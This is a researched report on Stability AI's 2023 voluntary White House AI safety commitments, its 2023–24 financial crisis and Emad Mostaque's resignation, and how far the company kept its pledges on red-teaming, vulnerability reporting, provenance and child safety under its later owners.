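# Emad Mostaque's 2024 departure from Stability AI and what became of the company's voluntary AI commitments

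## What Stability AI promised in September 2023 and what it had done by February 2024

In September 2023, the London company Stability AI made eight voluntary promises about AI safety to the White House. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned as chief executive in March 2024, and the company survived with new investors and a new chief executive. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the promises into 30 yes-or-no tests and found public evidence that Stability AI had met 11.

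Stability AI trains generative models, which produce images, text, sound or video from a written instruction. Its best-known models are the Stable Diffusion family of image generators. Unlike OpenAI with GPT-4, it publishes its models' weights, the billions of numerical parameters that a model learns in training and that determine what it produces. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machine, alter it and build products on it, subject to a licence that forbids various unlawful or misleading uses. Ben Brooks, the company's head of public policy, wrote in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that developers had downloaded its models over 100 million times by November 2023. Citing Everypixel, he also wrote that Stable Diffusion was behind up to 80 percent of all AI-generated images.

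Mostaque had taken a public position on AI risk before Stability AI made its September 2023 promises. In a company letter to two US senators dated 13 May 2023, he noted that he was one of the few chief executives in the industry to have joined an open letter on AI that March (Stability AI, 2023).

### The eight pledges

Stability AI signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments on 12 September 2023, together with Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI. Seven other companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed in July. The White House's announcement that day, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), presented the pledges as a bridge to government action while an executive order was being prepared.

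The September group accepted the wording of the White House's three-page *Voluntary AI Commitments*. Some of the commitments apply only to models "within scope", a limit that matters a good deal for Stability AI.

| Pledge | What the signatories promised | Only for models in scope? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Attack their own models before major releases, with help from independent experts, to find dangers ranging from weapons to bias; disclose the procedures; advance safety research | In part |
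| 2. Information sharing | Establish or join a forum for shared safety standards; engage with governments, civil society and academia | No |
| 3. Security of weights | Limit staff access to unreleased weights, store them securely and watch for insider threats | Yes |
| 4. Vulnerability reporting | Offer bounties, contests or prizes to outsiders who disclose weaknesses responsibly, or add AI systems to an existing bug bounty | Yes |
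| 5. Provenance | Mark AI-made sound and images with a watermark, provenance data or both; build tools that recognise the company's own output; work with peers on standards | In part |
| 6. Public reporting | Publish capabilities, limitations, safety evaluations and the results of adversarial tests for significant new releases | Yes |
| 7. Research on societal risks | Empower trust and safety teams, advance safety research and privacy, protect children | No |
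| 8. Society's greatest challenges | Support AI research on problems such as climate change and cancer; support AI education for students, workers and citizens | No |

Pledge 2 is weaker in its detail than in its title. The title describes working toward sharing information on safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to get around safeguards. The text below it commits signatories to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" in which companies develop and adopt common standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency. The forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about new capabilities and threats, but no company promised to share any. Signatories did promise to engage closely with governments, including the US government, "as appropriate".

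The White House's public announcement went further than the pledge's actual wording. It said the companies were committing to share information across the industry and with governments, including information on attempts to circumvent safeguards. Under the actual wording, a company that joined a standards group and talked regularly to officials could fairly claim to have kept the pledge, even if it never reported a case of a user getting past its filters.

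Pledge 4 is more concrete. It is based on the premise that models may still have weaknesses after thorough red-teaming, so the signatories promised "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" to give outsiders a reason to look for them. A company that already ran a bug bounty for its software could extend it to its AI systems instead. The weaknesses include unsafe behaviour by the model itself, so a programme that covered only break-ins to the company's servers would not fulfil the pledge. This is probably the easiest of the eight pledges for an outsider to check, because a company has to advertise a bounty to attract participants.

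### Scope, duration and enforcement

Where a September commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to those "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model" of the company that signs. The threshold for the July signatories was the industry frontier, which the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) illustrated with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. Brooks told the senators that open models may be hundreds of times smaller than a closed model such as GPT-4, so Stability AI's language models would probably never have met the July threshold. A new model meets the September threshold if it is more powerful than the company's own best, even if it is far behind OpenAI's models.

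The word "overall" makes it hard to tell which models some of the pledges cover. Stability AI made image, language, audio and video models, and the document has no rule for ranking one kind against another. Within three months of signing, the company had published technical papers on a small language model, Stable LM-3B, and a video generator, Stable Video Diffusion. There is no obvious way to decide whether either was more powerful overall than the company's best image model, so it is unclear whether the duties to red-team, report publicly and offer bounties applied to them. Pledges 2, 7 and 8 avoid this problem because they do not depend on any particular model.

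The September text also has qualifications that the July text lacks. Companies are to look for biological, cyber and other dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and to share information in ways consistent with privacy law and their contracts. A general clause adds that responsibilities differ with a company's role in developing AI. The first qualification is reasonable for a maker of image generators, which are of little use for designing a pathogen. But it does not excuse the company from testing for the harms that image generators plainly can cause, such as deceptive or abusive pictures of real people.

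The companies "intend" the pledges to hold "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The pledges have no calendar end date and don't specify which country's regulations would count, which is ambiguous for a British company that made its promises in Washington. They also include no exception for a change of chief executive or owner.

The White House created no mechanism to monitor what the companies did or to inform the public about it, which Wang and colleagues call a key design flaw. They also note that voluntary measures carry no penalties. The White House described the companies as undertaking the commitments immediately but set no deadline for measures such as a bounty. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies making future pledges publish a report six months after signing. Under that rule, Stability AI's report would have been due in March 2024, the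 month Mostaque resigned.

Most of these terms suit a company that releases its model weights publicly. Pledge 3 covers "proprietary and unreleased model weights", so Stability AI had to protect a model's weights from theft only until it published them. Nothing in the text prohibits publication. The closest restriction is a line in the September announcement, where the companies agree that weights should be released only when they intend it and have considered the security risks.

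Provenance fits open weights less well, because people who run downloaded weights on their own computers control the software around the model and can leave out the step that adds a watermark. Vulnerability reporting arguably matters more for open weights than for closed ones. OpenAI can change a model on its own servers when it learns of a flaw, but Stability AI cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, so learning of a flaw sooner means fewer flawed copies.

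### The record up to February 2024

In August 2023, a month before it signed the commitments, Stability AI took part in a public red-teaming event at DEF CON, a hacker conference. Brooks called the event the first large-scale public evaluation of AI models. Google's *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI* describes thousands of outside security researchers searching for problems there, with the White House and several companies involved. This was the kind of external testing pledge 1 is about, but the pledge concerns new releases, so the event does not replace tests of the models that followed.

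The company was also in regular contact with legislators. Brooks testified at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on copyright on 12 July 2023, and his written evidence is in Brooks (2023), *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*. On 12 September, the day of the White House signing, he appeared before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, according to the transcript, *Large language models* (2023). On 27 October, BigDATAwire (2023) carried the company's announcement that he and Mostaque would attend the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The Senate AI Insight Forum, for which Brooks wrote the statement with the download figures, met on 29 November, according to the date on Schumer (2023), *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*.

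All of this is engagement with governments, and pledge 2 requires little more than that, but it was mostly advocacy. Schumer's forum covered transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright, and Brooks used his statement to defend open models and urge caution over mandatory disclosure, audit and licensing rules. He did not report any dangerous capability the company had found, or describe how users had tried to get past its safeguards.

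Brooks described how the company thought about misuse, in terms of four lines of defence. First, developers can make a model safer before release, and he wrote that Stability AI filtered unsafe content from its training data, adjusted its models to reduce bias and disclosed known risks. Second, whoever hosts a model can filter prompts and outputs, as the company did on its own services. Third, users remain subject to ordinary laws, such as those on fraud and defamation. Fourth, other AI systems can detect harmful material once it is in circulation. None of the four gives outsiders a way to report a flaw to the company, which is an odd omission because Brooks's main argument for open models was that researchers can "look under the hood" and identify risks and vulnerabilities. That argument is a good one, but it is much stronger if researchers can report what they find.

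The company had made more progress on provenance. By the date of the forum, Brooks wrote, it was applying imperceptible watermarks and provenance metadata to images made through its own interfaces, so that social media platforms and search engines could recognise them. The May 2026 version of Stability AI's web page *Stable Safety* links the company's provenance work to the C2PA standard, under which files carry Content Credentials, signed metadata that records how an image, video or sound file was made. The company's measure covered only its own services. Because Stable Diffusion's weights were open, people could also run downloaded copies, and images from those copies would carry such marks only if the person running the copy chose to add them.

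Stability AI's clearest step on information sharing came in February 2024, when it announced that it was joining the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of companies, universities and other bodies that NIST had convened to work on AI safety. NIST (2024) presented the consortium to the press on 8 February. A membership list from NIST (2024), dated 7 February, lists Stability AI as a "Provisional Member". This meets the literal wording of pledge 2, which was to establish or join a forum. Wang and colleagues accepted the consortium as such a forum for every company they scored, but found it unclear whether it served to share information about risks.

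### The vulnerability-reporting test

In the same month Adam Jones, writing in a personal capacity, published a test of how well the signatories received reports of flaws. The test covered ordinary cybersecurity holes and model vulnerabilities, which he defined to include misuse, bias, leaks of private data and "jailbreaks" (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). He reviewed each company's reporting process, submitted test reports to see whether it worked, and gave the company a mark out of 20.

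Stability AI scored 1, the lowest of 16 entries. Scale AI came next with 4, and IBM and Palantir had 5 each. Google and Nvidia had full marks. The standard was not demanding. Jones remarked that a company would earn 17 points just by listing a contact email address and responding to queries, which would have put it in the top five. Stability AI, with one point, cannot have been doing both. Jones also found a plain email address for every company's press contact within minutes, so Stability AI was evidently able to publish one.

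Stability AI's size does little to excuse its score. Cohere, another start-up that signed on the same day, scored 12, and Inflection, a start-up from the July group, scored 16. Amazon and Adobe, both large companies, also did badly, scoring 6 each. Companies generally handled cybersecurity reports much better than reports about their models, and those that used one procedure for both tended to score higher.

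Stability AI's mark of 1 is strong but indirect evidence that it broke pledge 4. Jones drew on both British and American commitments, and the British government had described good practice in this area as a clear, public and user-friendly process for receiving reports about models. He listed Stability AI only under the American commitments, which are about rewards, and his scores did not systematically track whether a company offered a bounty. But a bounty needs some way for people to submit flaws and get an answer, and the White House had announced the pledge as a "robust reporting mechanism" through which companies would find and fix problems quickly. A one-off contest could in principle have satisfied the wording without a permanent contact point, but the DEF CON event was over before the company signed.

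By May 2026, the *Stable Safety* page listed an email address for reporting misuse. This does not show that the address existed in February 2024 or that anyone answered the emails sent there.

Mostaque was still chief executive when Jones published his scores, and resigned the following month. His departure therefore cannot have caused this failure, but the company's money trouble had already begun and may have contributed to it.

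## Money trouble, departures and Mostaque's resignation, October 2023 to June 2024

Stability AI signed the White House commitments in September 2023, and by October it was leaving large bills unpaid. Most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from Forbes, which obtained an internal forecast from that October and cited more than 30 current and former employees, investors and industry experts. The company confirmed very little at the time, but accounts it filed much later match the leaked figures on one important point.

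### The October forecast

The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion creator Stability AI fights for survival amid financial turmoil* relays Forbes's main figures. Managers expected 2023 costs of $153 million, with $99 million for computing and $54 million for staff, and revenue of $11 million. The company had less than $4 million in cash.

The computing costs were mostly for processors Stability AI rented from cloud companies. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Stability AI defaulted on payments to AWS, owed Google Cloud and CoreWeave*, the forecast showed that the company was underpaying Amazon by $1 million for July and did not plan to pay the $7 million due for August. It also owed $1 million to Google and $600,000 to CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company. These amounts total $9.6 million, more than twice the cash it had, excluding Amazon's bills for September and October.

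The forecast implies that costs would exceed revenue by $142 million for the year, or nearly $12 million a month. At that rate, $4 million would last about ten days. Bergen and Metz (2023), in *Fresh off an Intel investment, Stability AI looks for buyers*, give a lower estimate. Their unnamed sources put spending on bills and payroll at roughly $8 million a month in October, and Mostaque wrote in a since-deleted post on X that the company was on track for $3 million of revenue in November. With those figures, the cash would last about three and a half weeks. The lower estimate may count only what the company was paying, while the forecast included computing it had used but not paid for.

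Intel's investment that October gave Stability AI more time, but it is unclear how much. Bergen and Metz reported that Intel invested just under $50 million through a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. Forbes later reported that Intel had put in only $20 million, and The Decoder's *Stability AI reportedly runs out of money and in negotiations to sell* describes most of that as computing power. Even $20 million in cash would have covered only about seven weeks of the gap in the forecast, or four months of the smaller one. *Lightspeed and Coatue back GenAI unicorn Stability AI in fresh funding round* (Nicol-Schwarz, 2024) cites sources who said the company had committed most of Intel's money to buying access to Intel hardware. A company spokesperson had told Bergen and Metz that the capital received so far was not contingent on any specific hardware or cloud service.

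The company's filed accounts allow a partial check of the leaks. Endole's *Stability Ai Ltd*, a summary of its British filings, gives figures for the end of 2024 and the change from a year earlier. These imply that at the end of 2023 the company had about £3.3 million in cash, a little over $4 million, and liabilities of £55.9 million against assets of £12.3 million. Its cash was therefore about as low as Forbes had reported for October, despite Intel's investment. The liabilities may include loans as well as cloud bills, and the figures for the two years may not cover exactly the same companies. Stability AI didn't file its 2023 accounts until December 2024, so nobody could have used them to check the leaks during the crisis.

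Managers planned to close the gap by renting out computing capacity to other companies. According to Data Center Dynamics, the October forecast put revenue from this business at $139 million in 2024, about 98 percent of the total. The company told investors it would offer "managed services", but one employee told Forbes that "there wasn't any management happening". The company's more conventional sales efforts were going badly. *Instability at Stability AI*, another summary of Forbes's reporting, lists failed attempts to reach deals with Samsung, Snap, Canva and governments including Singapore's.

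Lack of money is a poor excuse for the company's failure to give outsiders a working way to report flaws in its models. The company spent about $270,000 a day on computing. A $100,000 prize fund would have cost less than half a day's computing, and an email address almost nothing. Disorganisation seems a more likely cause. *Inside the $1 billion love affair* (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024) quotes a former employee who said there was "literally no structure in place in the business at all" and described London staff who worked on a marketing strategy one day and something completely different the next.

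### The investors turn against Mostaque

Coatue, a New York hedge fund, and Lightspeed, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, led the $101 million funding round in 2022 that valued Stability AI at $1 billion. Mathews and Garfinkle used hundreds of pages of documents and interviews with 20 investors, former employees and founders of other Coatue-backed companies to reconstruct how the investors' relationship with Stability AI failed. One of their sources said that Sri Viswanath, the Coatue partner on Stability AI's board, had told the company by the end of January 2023 that it should hire a new chief executive.

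The investors also wanted Mostaque to raise more money, and the company spent much of 2023 trying. A former employee recalled him saying that the confidential documents for prospective investors would be ready in two weeks, but said they were not. Mostaque replied that existing and strategic investors who asked for the documents had received them, and that the company had never begun a formal fundraising process. In June 2023 Forbes published an article alleging that he had exaggerated his credentials and the company's partnerships. He denied the allegations, but Mathews and Garfinkle's sources said his relations with the investors changed almost immediately. One investor recalled that Mostaque became distant soon afterward.

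Lightspeed told Stability AI's leaders that the company's cash position had surprised it and that some recent figures were inconsistent with earlier discussions, according to documents that Mathews and Garfinkle reviewed. These documents are better evidence of a breakdown in trust than the anecdotes about Mostaque's manner, because they date from before anyone had to explain his resignation.

Gaurav Gupta of Lightspeed, one of the company's investors, gave up his role as a board observer that autumn, which Bloomberg attributed to differences over the company's direction. Coatue, another investor, gave up its board seat on 5 October, apparently because of a conflict of interest, as Intel was investing in Stability AI and Coatue held a significant stake in Intel's rival AMD.

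On 24 October Coatue wrote to the company's leaders, calling for Mostaque to resign and for the company to negotiate a sale. According to Bergen and Metz's sources, Coatue blamed his leadership for the loss of several senior managers and the company's weak finances. It also asked what the company had paid Mostaque, two other executives and his wife, Zehra Qureshi, who had been an executive there. It wanted non-executive directors to approve future bonuses. Mostaque told Mathews and Garfinkle that the board had always approved such payments. The company's spokesperson publicly credited his leadership with its success.

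Coatue could not remove Mostaque, who said that he held a majority of the votes and that no mechanism existed for dismissing him. After the two investors left, the board consisted of Mostaque, two of his executives and Jim O'Shaughnessy, an early investor. Joseph Jacks, another investor, sided with Mostaque and described the affair as an attempt by bad investors to throw a founder out of his own company.

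The company nevertheless began looking for a buyer. Bergen and Metz reported that it had approached Jasper, which makes AI marketing software, and Cohere, a fellow signatory of the White House commitments, and that Cohere declined to talk. The spokesperson said that several parties had expressed interest but "we are not trying to sell the company". A source told Mathews and Garfinkle that later talks with Hugging Face, which hosts open models, also ended without a deal.

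### Who left

The departures began before the White House signing. Bloomberg Tax's *Stability AI Head of Research Resigns From Startup* (2023) reported in June that David Ha, the head of research, had resigned. Mostaque confirmed that the company had also "let go" its chief operating officer, Ren Ito, and described the changes as "reconstituting leadership as we scale".

Bloomberg Law's *Stability AI General Counsel, HR Chief Depart From Startup* (2023), citing unnamed people, reported that the general counsel, Adam Avrunin, and the chief people officer, Ozden Onder, had both left in October, the month after the signing. Less than two months earlier, a company press release had presented them as part of its leadership. A general counsel would normally share responsibility for turning a public commitment into company procedure, so Avrunin's exit may well have affected the pledges, though no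 source makes that connection.

Ed Newton-Rex, who ran the company's audio work, resigned in November because he objected to its approach to using copyrighted material in training. The executives who reportedly left in the year to March 2024 included a chief technology officer and the vice presidents for research and development, engineering and applied machine learning (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

That month the company lost three researchers it could hardly replace, Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann and Dominik Lorenz. They and two others had written the core research behind Stable Diffusion, according to a Forbes report quoted in VentureBeat's *Stability AI founder and CEO Emad Mostaque resigns*. Rombach had led the team. Lorenz had been there only a short time, and Stability AI's *Expanding Our Leadership Team*, from 2023, lists him among its recent recruits. The three knew the design of the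 company's main product better than almost anyone, and would have been well placed to judge a report of a flaw in it. Tyler Saltsman, the director of supercomputing, also resigned around this time.

None of the people named here had a job title in safety or public policy. But Sifted reported that more than ten senior hires left over 12 months, and the published lists of departures are incomplete, so some safety or policy staff may also have left.

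### The resignation

Mostaque resigned as chief executive and left the board on 22 March 2024, days after the news about Rombach's team. Stability AI announced that he was leaving "to pursue decentralized AI", meaning AI that a few large companies do not control. He gave the same reason on X, writing that the decision was his own and that "you can't beat centralized AI with more centralized AI". He told Mathews and Garfinkle that he had been thinking for a month about leaving, and that "there are better CEOs than me to scale a business".

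Public records support Mostaque's claim that nobody could have voted him out. Bloomberg's *Stability AI Is No Longer Controlled by Former CEO Emad Mostaque* (2024) cites British filings showing that he owned at least 75 percent of the shares until October 2024, seven months after he resigned. He therefore remained the controlling shareholder throughout the interim period.

The rival account is that his investors forced him out. Metz and Bergen (2024), in *Stability AI's Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny*, reported that he resigned after quarrels with investors and waves of senior departures. Forbes went further, according to The Decoder's summary, and reported that he stepped down only after his backers united against him. There is very strong evidence that investors wanted him gone, but the evidence that they caused his decision is more circumstantial, because he had already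 resisted Coatue's demand for five months and Coatue had no new legal power over him in March.

By then the company had lost its best-known researchers and still needed cash. Mostaque could keep his job without his investors' consent, but he could not make anyone lend to the company or buy its shares. He also seems to have accepted part of the criticism. He admitted mistakes in managing the team, said the focus on revenue had begun only in late 2023, and wrote that with "a good new business CEO" the company would do very well.

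The two accounts are therefore compatible. Mostaque made the decision, probably because staying had become so damaging to the company he owned. Coatue and Lightspeed's return as investors in June 2024, alongside a new chief executive, fits this explanation but does not prove that they had made his exit a condition. Decentralised AI explains what he wanted to do next better than it explains why he left that week. He told Mathews and Garfinkle that his next project would develop AI models for countries, sciences and industries, and the infrastructure to connect them.

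### The interim chief executives

The board appointed Shan Shan Wong, the chief operating officer, and Christian Laforte, the chief technology officer, to run the company together while it searched for a permanent replacement. O'Shaughnessy, by then the board's chairman, expressed confidence that the pair would steer the company in "developing and commercializing" its products. The company's announcement of the handover does not mention the White House commitments or safety. Companies rarely list their policy promises when they change chief executives, so the omission is weak evidence of neglect, but the announcement gave outsiders no indication of who was now responsible for the pledges.

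Wong and Laforte's first large decision was to cut staff, which they announced to employees by memo on the evening of 17 April. Press reports differ on how many people lost their jobs. SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI to lay off 10% of its staff* (2024), relying on CNBC, gives 20 people out of about 200, UKTN's *AI startup Stability lays off 10% of staff* (2024) gives around 20, and McKay's *Stability AI Cuts 10% of Staff Following CEO's Exit*, also relying on CNBC, gives "more than 20". The memo gave no number, according to a Reuters report carried by PYMNTS.

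One of Sifted's unnamed sources said that all "non-essential" British staff, a majority of the team in the country, would go. This sounds much more drastic than the other reports but may not contradict them. Judging by Endole's figures, the British company had about 45 employees in 2023. If that was the whole British team, a majority would be 23 people or more. The best estimate is therefore a little over 20 people, with the British office probably losing the most.

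CNBC's source said the cuts fell mostly on operations. That would have spared most researchers, but safety work may still have been affected, since a company might count the staff who handle misuse reports as operations. In the memo, Wong and Laforte described a plan to reduce costs, strengthen support from investors and partners, and keep releasing products.

The company continued to release products. Shortly before the layoffs it opened Stable Diffusion 3, its most powerful image model yet, to outside developers, and in April it also released a music generator, Stable Audio 2.0. Stable Diffusion 3 was more likely than most of the company's models to meet the September threshold, so the duties to red-team, report publicly and offer bounties arguably began to apply just as the company was cutting staff. The company still made safety promises under its interim leaders, joining an industry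 child-safety pledge in April.

The layoffs were small compared with the company's losses. Khushi (2024), in *Stability AI discusses sale amid cash crunch, The Information reports*, cited the technology news site The Information as reporting that Stability AI had less than $5 million in revenue in the first quarter of 2024, lost more than $30 million, and owed close to $100 million in unpaid bills to cloud providers and others. Stability AI did not immediately respond to Reuters's request for comment.

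These figures imply costs of at least $10 million a month, not far below the rate in the October forecast. They also show that the plan to rent out computing had failed, because it needed about $35 million a quarter to stay on course. The Information's revenue figure for the whole quarter is lower than the $5.4 million that *Instability at Stability AI* gives for February alone. The quarterly figure is probably more reliable, because The Decoder attributes the February figure to a forecast.

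At the first quarter's rate, the unpaid bills equalled about five years of revenue. Stability AI could not realistically pay them from sales, and cutting 20 jobs would not have changed that. To survive, it needed patient creditors and either a buyer or new investors. The Information reported in May that the company had discussed a sale with at least one potential buyer in the preceding weeks. The Decoder suggested that a buyer might mainly want the 70 to 90 remaining AI researchers and engineers, some of the technology and the Stable Diffusion name. In June, the company announced a rescue by new and existing investors, and Prem Akkaraju, a former head of the visual effects company Weta Digital, became chief executive.

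## The new owners and the company's safety work, June 2024 to December 2026

The June 2024 rescue brought Stability AI new money, removed most of its debts and replaced most of its board. On 25 June, Stability AI (2024) named Akkaraju as chief executive and Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, as executive chairman. The investors included the venture capital firm Greycroft, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Coatue and Lightspeed, the two firms that had fallen out with Mostaque. Greycroft and Coatue each took a board seat. Wong and Laforte, who had run the company since March, returned to their old jobs as heads of operations and technology.

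The company did not disclose how much it had raised. SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI appoints new CEO and closes funding round reportedly worth $80M* (2024) takes the $80 million figure from the Wall Street Journal, which also reported that the investors had persuaded suppliers to forgive more than $100 million of debt and $300 million of future spending obligations. These concessions were probably worth more to the company than the cash. It had been losing at least $10 million a month, so $80 million would have lasted eight months at most, and without the debt relief, creditors could have claimed all of it.

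Mostaque kept his controlling stake of at least 75 percent until October 2024, about four months after the rescue. The company did not explain in its announcements how he lost control. New shares for the investors would have diluted his stake, and he may also have sold or given up some of it. A shareholder with three-quarters of the votes can normally replace a British company's directors, so the new investors probably had his agreement, or at least knew that he would not oppose them.

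At a conference that December, Akkaraju said the company had "a clean balance sheet, no debt, nothing" (Hays, 2024, *Stability AI's new CEO, hired six months ago, says business growing*). This fits the reported debt forgiveness, which roughly matches what the company had owed in the spring. He also claimed "triple digit growth" but declined to disclose revenue. Revenue had been under $5 million in the first quarter of 2024, so even doubling it would have left the company a small business. He said Apple had been closer to bankruptcy in 1997, when it was 90 days away, than Stability AI had been. That is hard to believe, because Stability AI had enough cash for a few weeks at best in October 2023.

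### A narrower business

The new managers gradually turned the company toward tools for professional music, games and film production. It formed alliances with Universal Music in October 2025 and Warner Music a month later, according to Dina (2026), in *Universal, Warner and Sony just bought into an AI model*. On 25 August 2026 Stability AI (2026) announced a $76 million funding round that included Universal, Warner, Sony Music and the games publisher Electronic Arts. The company put total funding since Akkaraju's appointment at $232 million, including convertible notes. If the first round did raise $80 million, the company must have raised another $76 million between the two announcements. It gave no dates for the notes, which count as debt until they turn into shares, so it is unclear whether they qualify Akkaraju's claim of December 2024.

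Dina notes that the company disclosed no valuation and still faces copyright cases. But by September Akkaraju was predicting that within a year the company's tools would be essential to making all music, according to the headline of Cheng's *Stability AI CEO* (2026).

The company also became less consistent about open weights, though Parker had said in June 2024 that he was committed to its open-source principles. In 2026, it released the weights of the three smaller Stable Audio 3.0 models and kept the fourth and largest closed, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Stability AI launches new audio models that can generate 6-minute music tracks*. The pledges on provenance and vulnerability reporting are easier to keep for a closed model, because the company controls every copy.

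### Child safety across the change of management

Stability AI made its most substantial safety promises after 2023 during the interim period. In April 2024, the month of the layoffs, it joined a pledge organised by Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to combat child sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit that promotes responsible technology. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* is much more specific than the White House commitments. The company promised to remove child sexual abuse material (CSAM) from its training data and to keep pictures of children separate from adult sexual content in that data, because a model trained on both may be able to combine them. It also promised to stress-test its models, to include provenance data "by default in any image or video that our models output", and to publish a progress report every year from 2025.

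Stability AI also promised to put a child-safety section in its model cards, the documents that describe a model to its users. The card for *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large*, as reproduced by the hosting company Replicate, has a safety section that covers harmful content, misuse and privacy but does not mention children. Replicate put its own support address on the card, so its copy may differ from the original in other ways too.

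Stability AI joined the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and removes CSAM online, within two weeks of the rescue. IWF (2024) announced the partnership on 8 July. Membership gave the company access to a list of hashes, digital fingerprints of confirmed abuse images, which let it recognise those images when someone uploaded them. In the announcement, Ella Irwin, Stability AI's senior vice president of integrity, said the foundation had already put the company in touch with experts, so the relationship probably began before Akkaraju arrived.

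Irwin is the only head of the integrity team named in these documents. The company's later report on the year to April 2025 describes the team's work in some detail, including red-teaming, moderation and reports to the authorities, but does not name the team's head, so it is unclear how long Irwin stayed or who replaced her if she left.

In February 2026 Stability AI announced that it had joined the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against online child sexual exploitation. Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025* lists it among thirteen companies that joined in 2025, so the announcement may have come late. Stability AI also gives two dates for its entry into Pathways, the coalition's programme of advice for companies building up their child-safety work. The date is 2025 in the membership announcement but July 2024 in its own transparency report. The discrepancy is minor, but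 most of the evidence about the company's safety work comes from its own statements, and nobody outside the company seems to check them.

The coalition is relevant to pledge 2, on information sharing, as well as to child protection. Stability AI described the coalition's members as "pooling knowledge, identifying threats", which is closer to the pledge's title than anything known about the company's part in the NIST consortium. But the coalition deals with one kind of harm, and Stability AI has not said what it has contributed.

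### The transparency report

By October 2025 Stability AI had published its first *Annual Integrity Transparency Report*, covering April 2024 to April 2025. It is the fullest public account of the company's safety work. The report concentrates on child safety and deals with image, video, 3D and audio models, but not language models.

According to the report, the integrity team and outside experts red-teamed models before release, tested every generative model for its ability to produce CSAM, and found problems in none. They used prompts for adult nudity and sexual activity instead of CSAM, assuming that a model that resists those prompts is unlikely to produce sexual images of children. There is a good legal reason for using a proxy. According to *Safety by Design*, Thorn's annual progress report (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), Meta, which joined the same pledge, explained to Thorn that US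 federal law prohibits creating CSAM even for safety testing.

The proxy is sensible, but the perfect score is less informative than it looks. Stability AI did not disclose how many models it tested, how many prompts it used or what would have counted as a failure. Its policy was to retrain a model before release if it showed harmful capabilities, so the score may describe only the corrected versions. People who download open weights can also train a model further on sexual images, which may restore abilities the company had removed.

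In a test with a stronger design, a British police unit, the Online CSEA Covert Intelligence Team, worked with the company to red-team Stable Diffusion 3 before its release. The exercise produced no CSAM. The company opened the model to outside developers in April 2024 and released the weights of a smaller version in early June, so the exercise took place before the new owners arrived, when the company was at its poorest. This is good evidence that the upheaval did not stop serious external testing, at least for this harm.

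The work on training data was less thorough. Stability AI compared "a subset" of its current training data with hash lists from Thorn and the Internet Watch Foundation and found no matches. It did not disclose the size of the subset, and its April 2024 promise to detect and remove CSAM was not limited to part of the data. Hash lists also can be used to find only images that someone has already found and catalogued. The company used classifiers to filter out other sexual content.

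During the year, Stability AI sent 13 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Several of these may concern the same user. According to Portnoff and Simpson, Anthropic sent 859 over roughly the same period. The comparison shows little about which company's users behaved worse, because Anthropic's number depends on how many people upload images to its services. Stability AI's number covers only activity on its own platform, since the company cannot see what people do with downloaded models. Stability AI received no reports of CSAM from users, which could mean that there was little to report or that few people knew where to report it.

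In the report, the company is most candid about provenance. Images, video and some audio made through its programming interface (API) carry cryptographically sealed Content Credentials that record the model's name and version. Its openly released models do not have this feature built in, and the company acknowledged that this needed further work. The White House commitment on provenance leaves some room for this gap, but the specific measures in the child-safety pledge include provenance data in "any image or video" from the company's models, with no exception for open weights. By the company's own account, it had not kept that promise a year after making it.

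Provenance on the company's own services may have weakened. Brooks told senators in November 2023 that the company applied imperceptible watermarks as well as metadata. The 2025 report describes only metadata as in use, and mentions that other watermarking methods had reduced image quality. If the company dropped its watermarks, it still satisfied the White House text, which accepts either method. But Portnoff and Simpson point out that people can strip Content Credentials from a file, and an invisible watermark is generally harder to remove.

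Thorn's progress report adds almost nothing to this account. Companies could answer a survey or link to a report of their own, and Stability AI chose the link. Thorn lists Amazon and Microsoft, among others, as also relying on existing reports. But companies that answered the survey could also have Thorn analyse what they had not yet done. Thorn told Metaphysic and Mistral, for example, that they had yet to assess whether their Content Credentials would withstand deliberate misuse. Thorn's findings on training data, stress-testing and provenance contain no entry for Stability AI. Thorn also said it had not audited or confirmed any company's information.

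Under its child-safety pledge, Stability AI is supposed to publish a report every year. The first appeared within six months of the end of the period it covered. On the same schedule, the second, covering the year to April 2026, was due by October 2026. If the company has published it, the report is hard to find. The company's safety page still advertised an "annual Transparency Report" in November 2026.

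### Reporting a flaw in 2026

On that page, as of November 2026, Stability AI gives an email address for reporting misuse and a form for users to appeal against a penalty. It does not mention a bounty, contest or prize, or set out a policy on how to disclose a flaw.

A company might also publish such a policy on a model card or in a code repository. On the Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large card, the company asks people to report "any issues with the model", which is broader than the safety page's invitation and covers model vulnerabilities as well as misuse. Software projects often include a security file that explains how to report flaws, but an index by Ecosyste.ms (2026) records none in the company's public code for Stable Audio 3. This is weak evidence that no policy exists, since the company could publish a single policy for all its projects elsewhere.

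Stability AI has also passed independent audits of its internal security controls, known as SOC 2 Type II and SOC 3, which it presented as reassurance for business customers about data protection. The audits may support the pledge to secure unreleased model weights, although the company did not mention weights in its announcement. They do not test whether a model produces harmful images, and the announcement includes no way to report a model that does.

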